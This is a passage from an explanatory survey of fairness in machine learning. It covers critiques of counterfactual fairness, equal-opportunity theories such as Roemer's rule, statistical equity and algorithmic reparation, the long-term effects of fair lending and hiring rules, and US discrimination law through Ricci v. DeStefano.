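If ability is independent of race, equal predictions at every level of ability should also close the overall gap. Because a gap remains, the network's estimate of ability probably still differs by race, so the method treats part of the racial gap as a difference in ability. Generali Lince and colleagues caution that bias may persist if the causal model is wrong, either because ability "remains entangled" with race or because the analyst estimates it badly. A low unfairness score therefore establishes fairness only if the causal model is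 right.

### Whether race is something a model can switch

A deeper objection is that the imagined change makes no sense, however good the data. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs this objection at modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one part of a causal graph without changing how the other parts work or what they mean.

The paper's first example is religion. A causal graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the Pope's authority and attendance at Sunday Mass. But these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. In a modular graph, the category "Catholic" would stay the same even if all Catholics went to a Saturday synagogue service instead of Mass.

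Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex and race work in a similar way. The causal graph of Berkeley admissions treats choice of department as a separate effect of sex. In their view, the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Sex would mean something else in a world without that expectation, so we can't use such a world to learn how an otherwise identical person of the other sex would have fared.

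Their main argument compares sex discrimination with discrimination based on earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be irrational and unkind, but the rejection would lack the special wrongness of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider significance in society. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no different. Sex discrimination is worse because of the pattern of treatment that the causal graph separates from sex and shows as its effects.

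Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, to help people debate when it is wrong to act on that category. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents their proposal as one possible solution. But the diagrams don't give a bank or a college a rule for scoring applicants.

Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. For example, researchers have sent employers job applications with different names to change the race that employers perceive. Nilforoshan and colleagues also suggest using perceived race to avoid some of the difficulty.

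This reply works for the last stage of the process. Changing the name on a CV can reveal how a recruiter reacts, but not what the CV would have contained if the applicant had gone to a better school. Counterfactual fairness is supposed to cover the earlier stages too. An analyst could avoid some of the problem by changing a specific event, such as a cut in a school's budget, instead of race, but the correction would then cover only the harm from that event.

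### Asking a different question

In *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chakraborti, Patra and Noble (2019) point out that people usually complain about a comparison, such as an employer hiring Harry instead of Barry. One of their conditions is that the employer should still prefer Harry if both men had the same protected traits. This is closer to how a rejected applicant thinks, but it still requires changing someone's race in the model.

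Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use "backtracking" counterfactuals. They keep a person's race and all the equations as they are, and ask what different starting conditions would have led to a different decision. The analyst first chooses an opportunity set, the changeable things that count as a person's opportunities. One of their criteria requires that, for each possible decision, the opportunities that could lead to it be the same for an individual as for people in general. Suppose an employer hires everyone from the majority group, but hires people from the minority only if they are qualified. This fails the criterion because people in general can get the job with or without qualifications, while a minority applicant needs them.

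Bynum and colleagues applied this criterion to 5,000 of the law school students and four predictors: one that guessed at random, one that used all the data, one that ignored race and sex, and one that satisfied counterfactual fairness. The results depended on what they counted as opportunity. When the opportunity set included the LSAT score, all four predictors failed, even the random one, because no predictor can make the scores equal across groups. Anyone who considers those unequal scores unfair would have to change what produced them before the students apply.

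## Definitions drawn from equal opportunity and repair

A law school that ranks applicants by LSAT score gives them all the same test, but many had less chance than others to prepare for it. Political philosophers disagree about whether this counts as equal opportunity. Computer scientists have turned several of their views into fairness definitions, and some researchers have gone further and proposed compensating people directly for past discrimination.

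### Three views of equal opportunity

On the formal view of equal opportunity, a position should go to whoever is best qualified for it now. An applicant's race or family connections are irrelevant, and so is the reason one applicant is better qualified than another. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that formal equality requires more than deleting the protected trait, because a test must also be equally accurate for every group. If expensive coaching inflates some students' SAT scores, ranking students by those scores violates formal equality. But the formal view allows what the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls "discrimination laundering", in which an employer promotes men over women because the men have more experience, even though managers once kept the women out of the work that provided it.

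John Rawls thought equal opportunity should start much earlier. In his view, children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they are born into. This principle applies mainly to schools and other institutions that develop people's abilities. Arif Khan and colleagues note that by the time a classifier scores an adult, it is too late to provide those opportunities, so computer scientists have reinterpreted Rawls's view as a rule for judging applicants.

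Luck egalitarians think Rawls leaves too much to chance. They accept unequal outcomes that result from people's own choices, but not those that result from luck, such as having rich parents.

In Hellman's example of Aliyah, the formal view allows an employer to reject her for lacking skills, no matter why she lacks them. Rawls would say that society owed her a better school. A luck egalitarian would not hold the effects of her poor schooling against her, but might hold her responsible for lessons she chose to skip.

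Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate choice from luck in this way. They describe a child born into a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. The family responds with more training, which encourages the child to practise harder. The resulting skill comes from both luck and effort, and there is no way to tell how much comes from each.

### Roemer's rule

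The economist John Roemer avoids dividing up each person's record by comparing people only with others in similar circumstances. His scheme has four steps:

1. Decide which circumstances people are not responsible for, such as their race or their parents' income. Roemer suggests that societies make this decision democratically.
2. Put people with the same circumstances into a group.
3. Rank the members of each group by their record, and treat each person's rank as a measure of effort.
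4. Give people at the same rank in different groups the same prospects.

Roemer reasons that no individual is responsible for how good the group's records are overall, so a fair measure of effort should leave that out. In symbols, if *F* is the distribution of benefits, *c* and *c′* are any two sets of circumstances and π is a person's percentile within the group, the rule is

F(benefit | c, π) = F(benefit | c′, π).

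Economists write Rawls's view in the same way, but replace π with an absolute level of talent and effort. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with two women and two men. Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. If years of education measure effort, the Rawlsian rule gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's rule gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group, so Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice even though both have five years of education.

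Here is how the rule would work for a college with four places and ten applicants (the scores are invented).

| Rank within group | Score, well-funded schools | Score, underfunded schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 86 | 72 |
| 3 | 82 | 66 |
| 4 | 78 | 60 |
| 5 | 74 | 54 |

If the college ranks everyone by score, it admits the applicants with 90, 86, 82 and 80. Under Roemer's rule it admits the top two from each group, so the applicant with 72 replaces the one with 82, because she ranked second among people with her kind of schooling and he ranked third among people with his. This also satisfies demographic parity, but so would admitting any two applicants from each group.

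If the college had a fifth place, it would have to choose between a candidate who scored 82 and one who scored 66, each ranked third in their own group. Ranking within groups doesn't produce a complete ranking of all candidates, which Arif Khan and colleagues call an "apples and oranges problem." The college could draw lots or break the tie by score, but using scores would bring back the effect of unequal schooling.

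Rank is also a poor measure of effort if the groups are coarse. The applicant with 72 may have had a private tutor, and the one with 82 may have spent his evenings caring for a sick parent. Smaller groups would capture more of these differences but make the ranks less reliable. If a college divides 1,000 applicants by two sexes, four races, three types of school and four income bands, it will have 96 groups with about ten people in each, so an applicant's rank will depend heavily on who else happened to apply.

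Another objection is that someone who would have been qualified with a better education may not be qualified now. Arif Khan and colleagues take this seriously because a bank, for example, needs borrowers who will repay. Among other options, they suggest that an employer set a minimum standard, choose by lottery among everyone who meets it, and train the people it selects.

How much the lottery helps depends on the minimum score. If the college required a 70, seven applicants would qualify, but only two of them from underfunded schools. A lottery for the four places would give those two an average of 1.1, barely more than the one they would get if the college ranked everyone by score. Arif Khan and colleagues think Roemer's rule suits college admissions better than most hiring, because students share the cost of developing their abilities.

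### What fairness definitions assume people deserve

Heidari and colleagues use these theories to identify the moral assumption behind each common fairness definition. They start from the equation

u = a − d,

where *a* is the benefit a person actually receives, *d* is the benefit the person deserves, and *u* is the difference. Equal opportunity then means that equally deserving people have the same chance of getting more or less than they deserve, whatever group they belong to.

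Suppose applicants with a positive label are qualified and deserve a job, and the others do not. A qualified applicant whom the classifier rejects has *u* = 0 − 1 = −1, and an unqualified applicant whom it accepts has *u* = 1 − 0 = 1. Requiring each error to be equally likely in every group, among applicants with the same label, gives equalized odds. Other assumptions about *a* and *d* give other definitions.

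| Definition | What a person deserves | What counts as the benefit | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | A positive decision | Rawls |
| Equalized odds | Whatever the label says | A positive decision | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | An error of either kind | Rawls |
| Equal predictive value | Whatever the model predicts | A positive label | Luck egalitarian |

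The assumption behind equal accuracy is hard to defend, because it treats an employee who is paid more than she deserves the same as one who is paid less. Heidari and colleagues compare the assumption behind equal predictive value, which seems odd at first, to the law on drunk driving. The law holds equally risky drivers equally responsible whether or not they have an accident, because those who avoid one are merely lucky.

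On this account, equalized odds and equal predictive value conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given case, so there is little reason to want to satisfy both definitions.

Equalized odds puts Rawls's theory into practice only if labels reflect nothing but factors for which people are responsible, and Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have affected the labels. In the two-group example, the labels fail this condition if underfunded schools lowered group B's base rate. The link between equal predictive value and Roemer's theory is also loose, because it treats everyone the classifier accepts as having the same rank, even though the classifier in that example accepts the top 45% of A and the top 27.5% of B.

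Heidari and colleagues also propose their own measure. Among models whose error stays below a chosen limit, the best is the one that gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit. The engineering firm could satisfy equal opportunity by turning away men at random, but that would not improve its score on this measure, because the women would be no better off. However, the measure compares group averages, so it no longer uses anyone's rank.

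Heidari and colleagues tested their method on data from 1,994 American communities, using a model that predicted violent crime. A method designed to balance errors between majority-white and other communities quickly removed the difference, but left the worse-off group with a much lower average benefit than the new method did. Because Heidari and colleagues made up the formulas for each community's benefit, the experiment shows that equal errors can accompany poor outcomes, but not how often this happens.

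### Compensating for a recorded gap

All of these definitions apply to a single round of decisions. Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020), in *Statistical Equity*, add past outcomes to the calculation. Their definition requires each group's past rate of positive outcomes plus its new selection rate to come to the same total:

P(Y = 1 | A) + P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Y = 1 | B) + P(Ŷ = 1 | B).

In the two-group example, assessors labelled 50% of A and 25% of B qualified. Suppose a company has 720 places for these 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each group. Demographic parity would give 360 places to each group. Statistical equity would give 235 to A and 485 to B, so that the percentage labelled qualified plus the percentage given places comes to 73.5% for each group.

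The formula gives the same answer whatever caused B's lower rate, but whether that answer is reasonable depends on the cause. If biased assessors missed half of B's 500 qualified applicants, all 485 people selected from B could be qualified. If the labels are accurate and B's rate is lower because its schools were worse, at least 235 of the 485 are not yet able to do the job.

To train a model, Mehrabi and colleagues minimise

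β × (violation of equity) + (1 − β) × (prediction error),

where a higher β gives more weight to equity. They tried this on two standard data sets with men and women as the groups, averaging the results over ten random splits of the data. With β at 0.5, accuracy in predicting who earns more than $50,000 fell from 84.8% to 82.0%, compared with 84.4% for a model trained towards demographic parity. On the COMPAS data it fell from 66.8% to 65.2%, compared with 66.4%. Equity reduced the gap between men and women in the combined past and new records about twice as much as parity did. This is unsurprising, because only the equity model was trained to reduce that gap.

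The COMPAS experiment also shows a weakness in the definition. The experiment's label is whether a defendant reoffended, which is not a benefit that someone gave or withheld. The formula favours leniency towards whichever sex reoffended more, even if nobody wronged that group.

Mehrabi and colleagues then asked 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between equity and parity in four scenarios.

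| Scenario | Preferred equity | Preferred parity |
|---|---|---|
| Two drawings of how to share resources | 134 | 16 |
| Student loans | 115 | 35 |
| Government-subsidised housing | 59 | 91 |
| College admission | 44 | 106 |

The study gives no clear evidence about which kinds of compensation the public would support. Its drawings were not a neutral test, since the one for parity showed some people with too little and others with more than they needed. In the loan scenario, equity took account of each student's own history of scholarships, whereas in the housing scenario it depended on how housing had been distributed among races in the past. People may accept compensation more readily when it is based on an individual's record, but equity did worst in the college scenario, which also used a fact about the individual, whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college.

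### Weighing the harm of a refusal

A bank could instead consider how much each mistake hurts. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) starts from equal opportunity, which requires a bank to refuse the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. Ramnarayan argues that a refusal does more harm to someone who earns $25,000 a year than to someone who earns $120,000. The lower earner might have used the loan to buy a car and get to a better job.

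His definition gives each wrongly refused loan a weight ψ(*b*), the value of the loan to a person with income *b*. For every group, the bank must have the same total of

Σ P(refused and income = b | group, would repay) × ψ(b),

added up over all incomes. If a loan's value is inversely proportional to income, a refusal at $25,000 counts 4.8 times as much as one at $120,000. Suppose everyone in one group earns the higher amount and everyone in the other earns the lower. A bank that wrongly refuses 24% of good borrowers in the richer group may then refuse only 5% in the poorer group.

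The weights depend on present income, so the bank need not find out who caused anyone's poverty. They also differ between rich and poor members of the same group, which reduces the reliance on group membership as a rough proxy for disadvantage. Ramnarayan acknowledges that the definition doesn't take history into account directly, and he did not test it on data.

Ramnarayan's definition would help Darnell, the man in Hellman's example whom employers underpaid because he is Black, only if he would repay the loan. If his low pay would cause him to default, the definition does not count refusing him as a mistake, so the refusal has no weight. Ramnarayan also leaves open how to weigh loans that people cannot repay, which may do the most harm to poor borrowers by trapping them in debt.

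### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, argue that most work on fair machine learning assumes a society in which people already succeed on merit, an assumption they call "algorithmic idealism". They reject the aim of treating groups evenly and want designers to use algorithms to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived of them. They also want designers to abandon a system when no version of it would be just.

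Legal reparations usually require an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim, and evidence linking the two. *Algorithmic Reparation* drops this requirement because much disadvantage comes from many institutions and habits acting together. An employer could therefore have a duty to repair harm that it did not cause. This duty is more demanding than Hellman's duty to avoid compounding injustice, which only requires the employer not to make matters worse.

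Davis and colleagues discuss Amazon's hiring tool, which kept using proxies for applicants' sex after the company had excluded sex as an input. They consider trying to ignore identity fundamentally flawed, because it also hides the disadvantage that a designer would need to correct.

The proposal is a framework for design, so two companies could adopt it and still disagree about how much to transfer and to whom. Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*. Zhang (2023) notes in *Redress and worldmaking* that philosophers dispute what "reparations" means. It can mean making up for a past wrong or building fairer institutions for the future, and a housing programme designed for one purpose may not serve the other.

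### Estimating the cost of repair in housing

In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) estimate what repair would cost in mortgage lending. They study mortgages because housing is one of the main ways Americans build wealth. They cite Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures that put median net wealth in 2019 at $184,000 for White people and $23,000 for Black people. Someone with less wealth has less money for a deposit and needs to borrow a larger share of a home's price, which makes a refusal more likely.

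So and colleagues carried out two case studies. One uses historical census data to examine how redlining between the 1940s and 1960s affected the housing wealth that different racial groups built. The other uses current mortgage data and a machine learning model of lending decisions to estimate how much money rejected Black applicants would need to qualify for prime loans, which have the best terms.

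As a simplified example, suppose a lender will finance at most 90% of a $300,000 home, so an applicant needs a $30,000 deposit. An applicant with only $10,000 is $20,000 short, and closing that gap for 5,000 such applicants would cost $100 million.

This approach partly avoids the objection that compensation selects unprepared people. The payment improves the applicant's finances, so the lender doesn't have to lower its standard. However, a deposit does not raise the borrower's income, and an estimate based on rejected applications leaves out people who never applied because they had no savings. Algorithms alone also cannot deliver reparations, according to So and colleagues, who see their model mainly as a tool for comparing policies.

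*Race-neutral vs race-conscious* compares the two approaches in special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans on terms designed for people whom ordinary lending serves badly. It estimates that programmes with race-based eligibility, if available nationally, would be two to three times as effective as existing kinds at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. This estimate is a model's prediction about a hypothetical programme. Race is also a coarse criterion, because some Black applicants have inherited wealth and some White applicants have none.

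The cost of a prime loan is only one measure of what people are owed. A government could instead try to estimate the wealth a family lost through redlining, which might be far more than a deposit. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that technologists should measure specific forms of past discrimination and make the correction proportional to them. This would be a firmer basis for correction than the recorded gap used in statistical equity, because part of that gap may have causes other than discrimination. But it requires a causal estimate of what would have happened without the discrimination, and that estimate would be as uncertain as the models used for counterfactual fairness.

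### Changing what comes before and after a decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that researchers have focused too much on the moment of decision. Adjusting a college's admissions formula, for example, can only partly offset unequal schooling. Drawing on theories of substantive equality, whose goal is to end social hierarchies, he recommends reforms that reduce the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm to people who receive an unfavourable one.

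In the two-group example, a government could improve schools for group B, and the company could offer training to the applicants it rejects. If better schools raised B's base rate to match A's, calibration and equalized odds would no longer conflict. Training would leave the conflict in place but make it matter less, because rejected applicants would lose less. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) similarly argues for changing the structure of housing decisions and considers policies that would make affordable housing easier for everyone to find.

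Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, include the consequences of decisions in a mathematical model and show that an institution can equalise both error rates and predictive value across groups by changing rewards or penalties until the groups behave alike. The same decision may then have different consequences for members of different groups, which replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another.

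Green's approach addresses causes that a classifier cannot change, such as school funding. It gives less help to an employer who does not control those causes and has to choose between two applicants before any reform takes effect.

### More routes to opportunity

Even if every child in the warrior society described by Jain and colleagues received the same training from birth, those with no talent for fighting would have no way to succeed, because the society rewards only one role and uses only one test. Following Fishkin, the paper calls such a test a bottleneck. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around.

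Hiring software that many employers share can create a severe bottleneck. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same service to screen CVs. Suppose an applicant applies to ten companies and has a 50% chance of being accepted by each. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1%. If they all follow the decision of the same classifier, that chance is 50%.

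Jain and colleagues want people with different abilities and histories to have several chances at opportunities they value. Companies could use different criteria, or add some randomness when a model cannot reliably tell applicants apart. A regulator could check whether the same people are being rejected everywhere, which no single company can see. Nobody would need to calculate what each applicant is owed, and an applicant could benefit even if her disadvantage didn't match any recognised group.

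This may do little for people whose disadvantage affects every measure an employer might use. Different classifiers can also favor the same traits. If all ten companies mark down employment gaps, a woman who left work to raise children may face ten rejections even though each company built its own model. As one remedy, Jain and colleagues suggest letting applicants explain such gaps when they apply.

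## What corrected decisions do to inequality over time

Relaxing a rule for a disadvantaged group can leave that group better or worse off a few years later. Suppose an employer hires a woman despite a gap in her work record. If she does well, her next application will show two years of good reviews. If she can't do the job and the employer dismisses her, it will show that instead. Either record will affect the next decision about her. The hiring decision thus changes her own prospects, whereas in the policing loop extra patrols changed the arrest records while crime stayed the same. A company can therefore satisfy a fairness definition now and still widen the gap it wanted to close.

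### Loans that raise or lower a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that sees applicants' credit scores and sets a cutoff for each group. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and a refusal changes nothing. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p*,

expected change in score = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

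In Liu and colleagues' simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if *p* is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at 80%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's, because the bank risks the whole loan to earn the interest. They prove that, under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. A fairness rule can make the bank lend to people whose chance of repaying is below 80%, which on average raises the scores of those above two-thirds and lowers the scores of those below it.

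They call the result improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on whether a group's average score rises, stays the same or falls. All three can happen in an invented example. Group B has 1,000 members, of whom 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 a 70% chance, 300 a 50% chance and 400 a 10% chance. Group A has 10,000 members, of whom 60% have a 90% chance, 30% a 70% chance and 10% a 50% chance. The bank maximizes its profit under each rule.

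| Rule | Loans to B | Average change in B's scores | Average change in A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100 | +5.3 | +31.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 407 | +2.7 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity | 600 | −4.5 | +31.5 |

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to 60% of each group. Half of its loans to B go to people with an even chance of repaying, who lose 37.5 points on average. The effect also depends on the groups' relative size. If A were only twice as large as B, the bank would lend to just 30% of each group under demographic parity, and B's average would rise by 6.8 points. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that a small disadvantaged group is more at risk of receiving too many loans. Equal opportunity can also give the group fewer loans than a profit-maximising bank would.

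The gap between A and B grows in every row of the table. "Improvement" means that a group does better than it did before, so a group can improve and still fall further behind the other.

Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the Black and white borrowers in the credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was so cautious that neither rule caused a decline.

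These results depend on the records being right. Suppose the 300 people in B whose records show a 50% chance of repaying actually have an 80% chance. The bank would make the same 600 loans under demographic parity, but B's average score would rise by 15.8 points instead of falling by 4.5. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when a bank underestimates a group, fairness rules help that group in a wider range of cases. So a bank can't tell whether demographic parity will help B unless it knows whether B's low scores come from biased records or from real disadvantage.

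As an alternative, they propose raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to the 300 people in B whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. That would raise B's average by 6.8 points and cost the bank as much as it earns from 100 repaid loans. But the bank would have to predict how a loan will affect the borrower as well as whether they will repay it.

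### When the same applicants return

Liu and colleagues study one round of lending, while *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated rounds. In that simulation, equal opportunity and demographic parity each eventually bring both groups to a good stable state and leave the lender better off, though demographic parity first harms the advantaged group temporarily. The simulation also uses different rules from Liu and colleagues' for how borrowers' prospects change, so it doesn't show that more rounds would have reversed their result.

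Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove that fairer cutoffs can also benefit the lender once borrowers' scores have changed, if people at the lender's break-even point become cheaper to serve, on average, after a loan than after a refusal. In their simulation with the same credit data, the profit-maximising cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. If repayment added 75 points and default removed 150, some cutoff of about 580 or lower was better for either the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. If repayment added 150 points, the figure was 550. The cutoff for white applicants did not change. Equalising refusal rates was less attractive to the lender because it also raised the cutoff for white applicants.

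They also found that harm may not show up in a lender's own figures. In an extreme version of the simulation, where repayment never raised a score and default still removed 150 points, lending to more Black applicants reduced their average chance of repaying but improved the lender's measured accuracy. Refusing someone with a 45% chance of repaying is a mistake 45% of the time. If that person first gets a loan, defaults and drops to a 20% chance, refusing them later is a mistake only 20% of the time.

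### A hiring rule that makes itself unnecessary

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about jobs. Their model has an entry-level market and a permanent one. The loop has four steps:

1. People decide how much to invest in skills by comparing the cost with the higher wage they expect.
2. Employers hire for entry-level jobs on the basis of that investment.
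3. Workers build individual reputations through their results, and employers in the permanent market hire on those reputations.
4. The share of a group's members who do well becomes the group's reputation, which makes it cheaper or more expensive for the next generation to gain skills.

Suppose two people are equally able and a skilled job pays $7,000 more. Training for it costs $5,000 for the person whose relatives and neighbours have such jobs and $9,000 for the other, so only the first trains. An employer who ignores group membership and hires whoever has trained will treat both consistently, but the second person's group will stay behind.

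Hu and Chen model a rule that requires employers to fill entry-level jobs with the same share of each group, so employers ask for less investment from the disadvantaged group. If meeting the lower requirement costs the second person $6,000, training becomes worthwhile. As more people from the group succeed, training gets cheaper for those who follow, and the two requirements converge. Hu and Chen prove that the market settles in a stable state where both groups do equally well and the rule no longer constrains anyone. They also prove that if employers still want more skilled workers than they can find, this state leaves some workers better off, and none worse off, than the unequal outcomes of hiring without the rule.

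The proof assumes that both groups have the same distribution of ability, which is a version of "we're all equal", and that a group's success lowers its members' training costs. Hu and Chen cite empirical work for the second assumption. If success did not lower these costs, for instance because schools stayed segregated and underfunded, employers would need to keep the lower requirement. Liu and colleagues' lending model has no such benefit to later generations, which helps explain why demographic parity looks better in Hu and Chen's model.

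### Changing the penalty instead of the cutoff

A lender can also leave its cutoff alone while someone else changes what happens after a missed payment. Suppose that, for any given chance of repaying, the share of people above it is at least as large in the advantaged group as in the disadvantaged group. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* proves that if the lender must use one cutoff for everyone, and nobody's chance of repaying is 0 or 1, no cutoff lets the disadvantaged group gain more on average than the advantaged group. To keep the gap from growing, the lender would have to make the advantaged group do worse without helping the disadvantaged group.

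In the example with groups A and B, cutting the loss for a default from 150 points to 50 would lower the chance of repayment at which a borrower breaks even from two-thirds to 40%. The 600 loans to B under demographic parity would then raise B's average by 17.5 points instead of lowering it by 4.5. A's average would rise by 37.5 points, so the gap would still grow, but by 20 points instead of 36. If the loss were cut only for B, the gap would grow by 14 points.

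The paper compares such changes in a simulation of mortgage lending to Black and white applicants in Massachusetts. The researchers estimated each applicant's risk of a late payment from four features, then simulated 20 rounds. When a late payment cost more than an on-time payment gained, and the penalty for paying late could be cut by a large amount, the best policy was to cut it for everyone. Ways to cut the penalty include limiting how far one late payment lowers a credit score and letting borrowers pause their payments on good terms during a crisis. Limiting the drop in credit score would do less for someone whose main problem is the unpaid debt.

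In other simulated populations, a policymaker who cared mostly about equality was more likely to do best by changing the cutoff, because harming the advantaged group also narrows the gap. One who cared mostly about total welfare was more likely to do best by reducing the penalty for the disadvantaged group alone.

### People who respond to the classifier

In *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) apply counterfactual fairness to a person's later outcome instead of the prediction. After the person responds to the prediction, their outcome should be the same as if they had belonged to the other group. They prove that no counterfactually fair predictor meets this requirement if group membership affects the current outcome and people's responses depend only on their background and their prediction.

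Suppose belonging to group B rather than group A lowers a woman's skill by 10 points. A counterfactually fair score gives her the same reward for effort as it would if she belonged to A. She would therefore improve by the same amount in either group, say 5 points, and the 10-point difference would remain.

For linear causal models, Zuo and colleagues construct a predictor that gives her a larger reward for each step she takes. It includes the square of the outcome she would have had in the other group, multiplied by a number *p₁*. With *T* as a constant that depends on the causal model and how strongly people respond,

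later difference = present difference × |1 − 2p₁/T|.

Setting *p₁* to *T*/4 cuts the difference from 10 points to 5, and setting it to *T*/2 removes it. On 1,000 simulated people, this predictor removed the later difference, while a counterfactually fair one left it unchanged. This predictor was also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.064 compared with 0.520. But the researchers generated the data from the equations that the method assumes. Anyone using the method on real applicants would need to know the right causal graph and how people respond. The model also assumes that everyone has the same capacity for effort, but someone with two jobs or a sick parent probably has less.

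Penn and Patty instead change the rewards and penalties attached to a decision. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B file a form on time, because filing takes more effort for B. An agency first equalises its error rates across the groups by adding some randomness to its decisions, then raises the fine for B until 60% of B also files on time. But people in B then pay more for the same offence, so the policy could widen the financial gap between the groups even though it closes the gap in behaviour. A larger reward for filing on time would avoid this. Penn and Patty therefore treat equal consequences as a separate fairness requirement, and prove that an institution can sometimes, but not always, meet it along with equal error rates and equal predictive value.

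### Evidence from real decisions

All of these results come from theorems or simulations. Some of the simulations start from real credit scores or mortgage applications, but the researchers chose how much a loan or a late payment would change a person's prospects. None of the studies applied a fairness rule to real applicants and tracked what happened to them.

*Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, offers some field evidence for the feedback loop. In Philadelphia court records, incarceration was associated with more convictions later, even after Laufer controlled for existing predictors of criminal risk. If prison causes some of those convictions, a high risk score that leads to a prison sentence can help produce the record that justifies the next high score. But the data are observational, and judges may have imprisoned people for reasons missing from the records.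 Laufer also measured convictions, which depend on police and courts as well as on what people do.

His study doesn't test a correction. Liu and colleagues cite older research on affirmative action in medical schools and companies. That research is closer to the question, but it concerns decisions made by people, not by a classifier. To test a lending rule, a bank would have to use it for some applicants and not for others, then track the finances of all of them, including those it refused, for several years.

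## How far US law allows correction for past discrimination

An employer that tried one of these corrections on real applicants could face lawsuits from both sides. If its classifier rejects more women than men, the women can claim disparate impact. If the employer then changes its decisions to accept more women, the men who lose places can claim disparate treatment. How a court should resolve that conflict depends partly on what it thinks discrimination law is for.

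### Protecting individuals or groups

Anticlassification is the view that discrimination law should protect individuals from decisions based on race or sex, whichever group they belong to and however good an employer's reasons. Antisubordination is the view that the law should address the standing of groups. Owen Fiss gave it an influential form in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), which argued that the Constitution should forbid practices that worsen the position of a group already at the bottom of society. On his view, a preference that helps such a group differs in kind from one that harms it.

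The two views often recommend the same thing. If the sales company's supervisors underrated the women, correcting the ratings gives each woman the score her own work earned, and neither side should object. But if the ratings were accurate and the women had worse territories, raising their scores would put some of them above men with better records because of their sex. Barocas and Selbst argued that only a commitment to antisubordination can justify correcting predictions that are accurate but unequal, and they saw little prospect that American law would make one.

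Their claim needs some qualification, because anticlassification doesn't obviously forbid the engineering firm from replacing its work-record classifier with the equally accurate practical test, which treats every applicant alike and happens to admit more women. Hellman's argument also offers a reason for correction that doesn't depend on the standing of groups, since Aliyah can complain about what happened at her own school. But Title VII doesn't require an employer to consider why a particular applicant lacks a skill.

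### Ricci v. DeStefano

The leading case on correcting a selection method began in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003 the city gave exams to 118 firefighters who wanted promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. City rules limited each promotion to the top three scorers, so the ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After the city threw the results out, 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

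In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam. The city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, which was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

The Black pass rate on New Haven's lieutenant exam was 54% of the white rate, well below the four-fifths threshold, but a disparity alone does not make an employer liable. The city would have lost a disparate impact case only if the exams were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and the Court found no strong evidence of either. One suggested alternative was to give the written exam less weight than the 60% it had carried, but the Court said that changing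 the weights after seeing the results might itself have been illegal.

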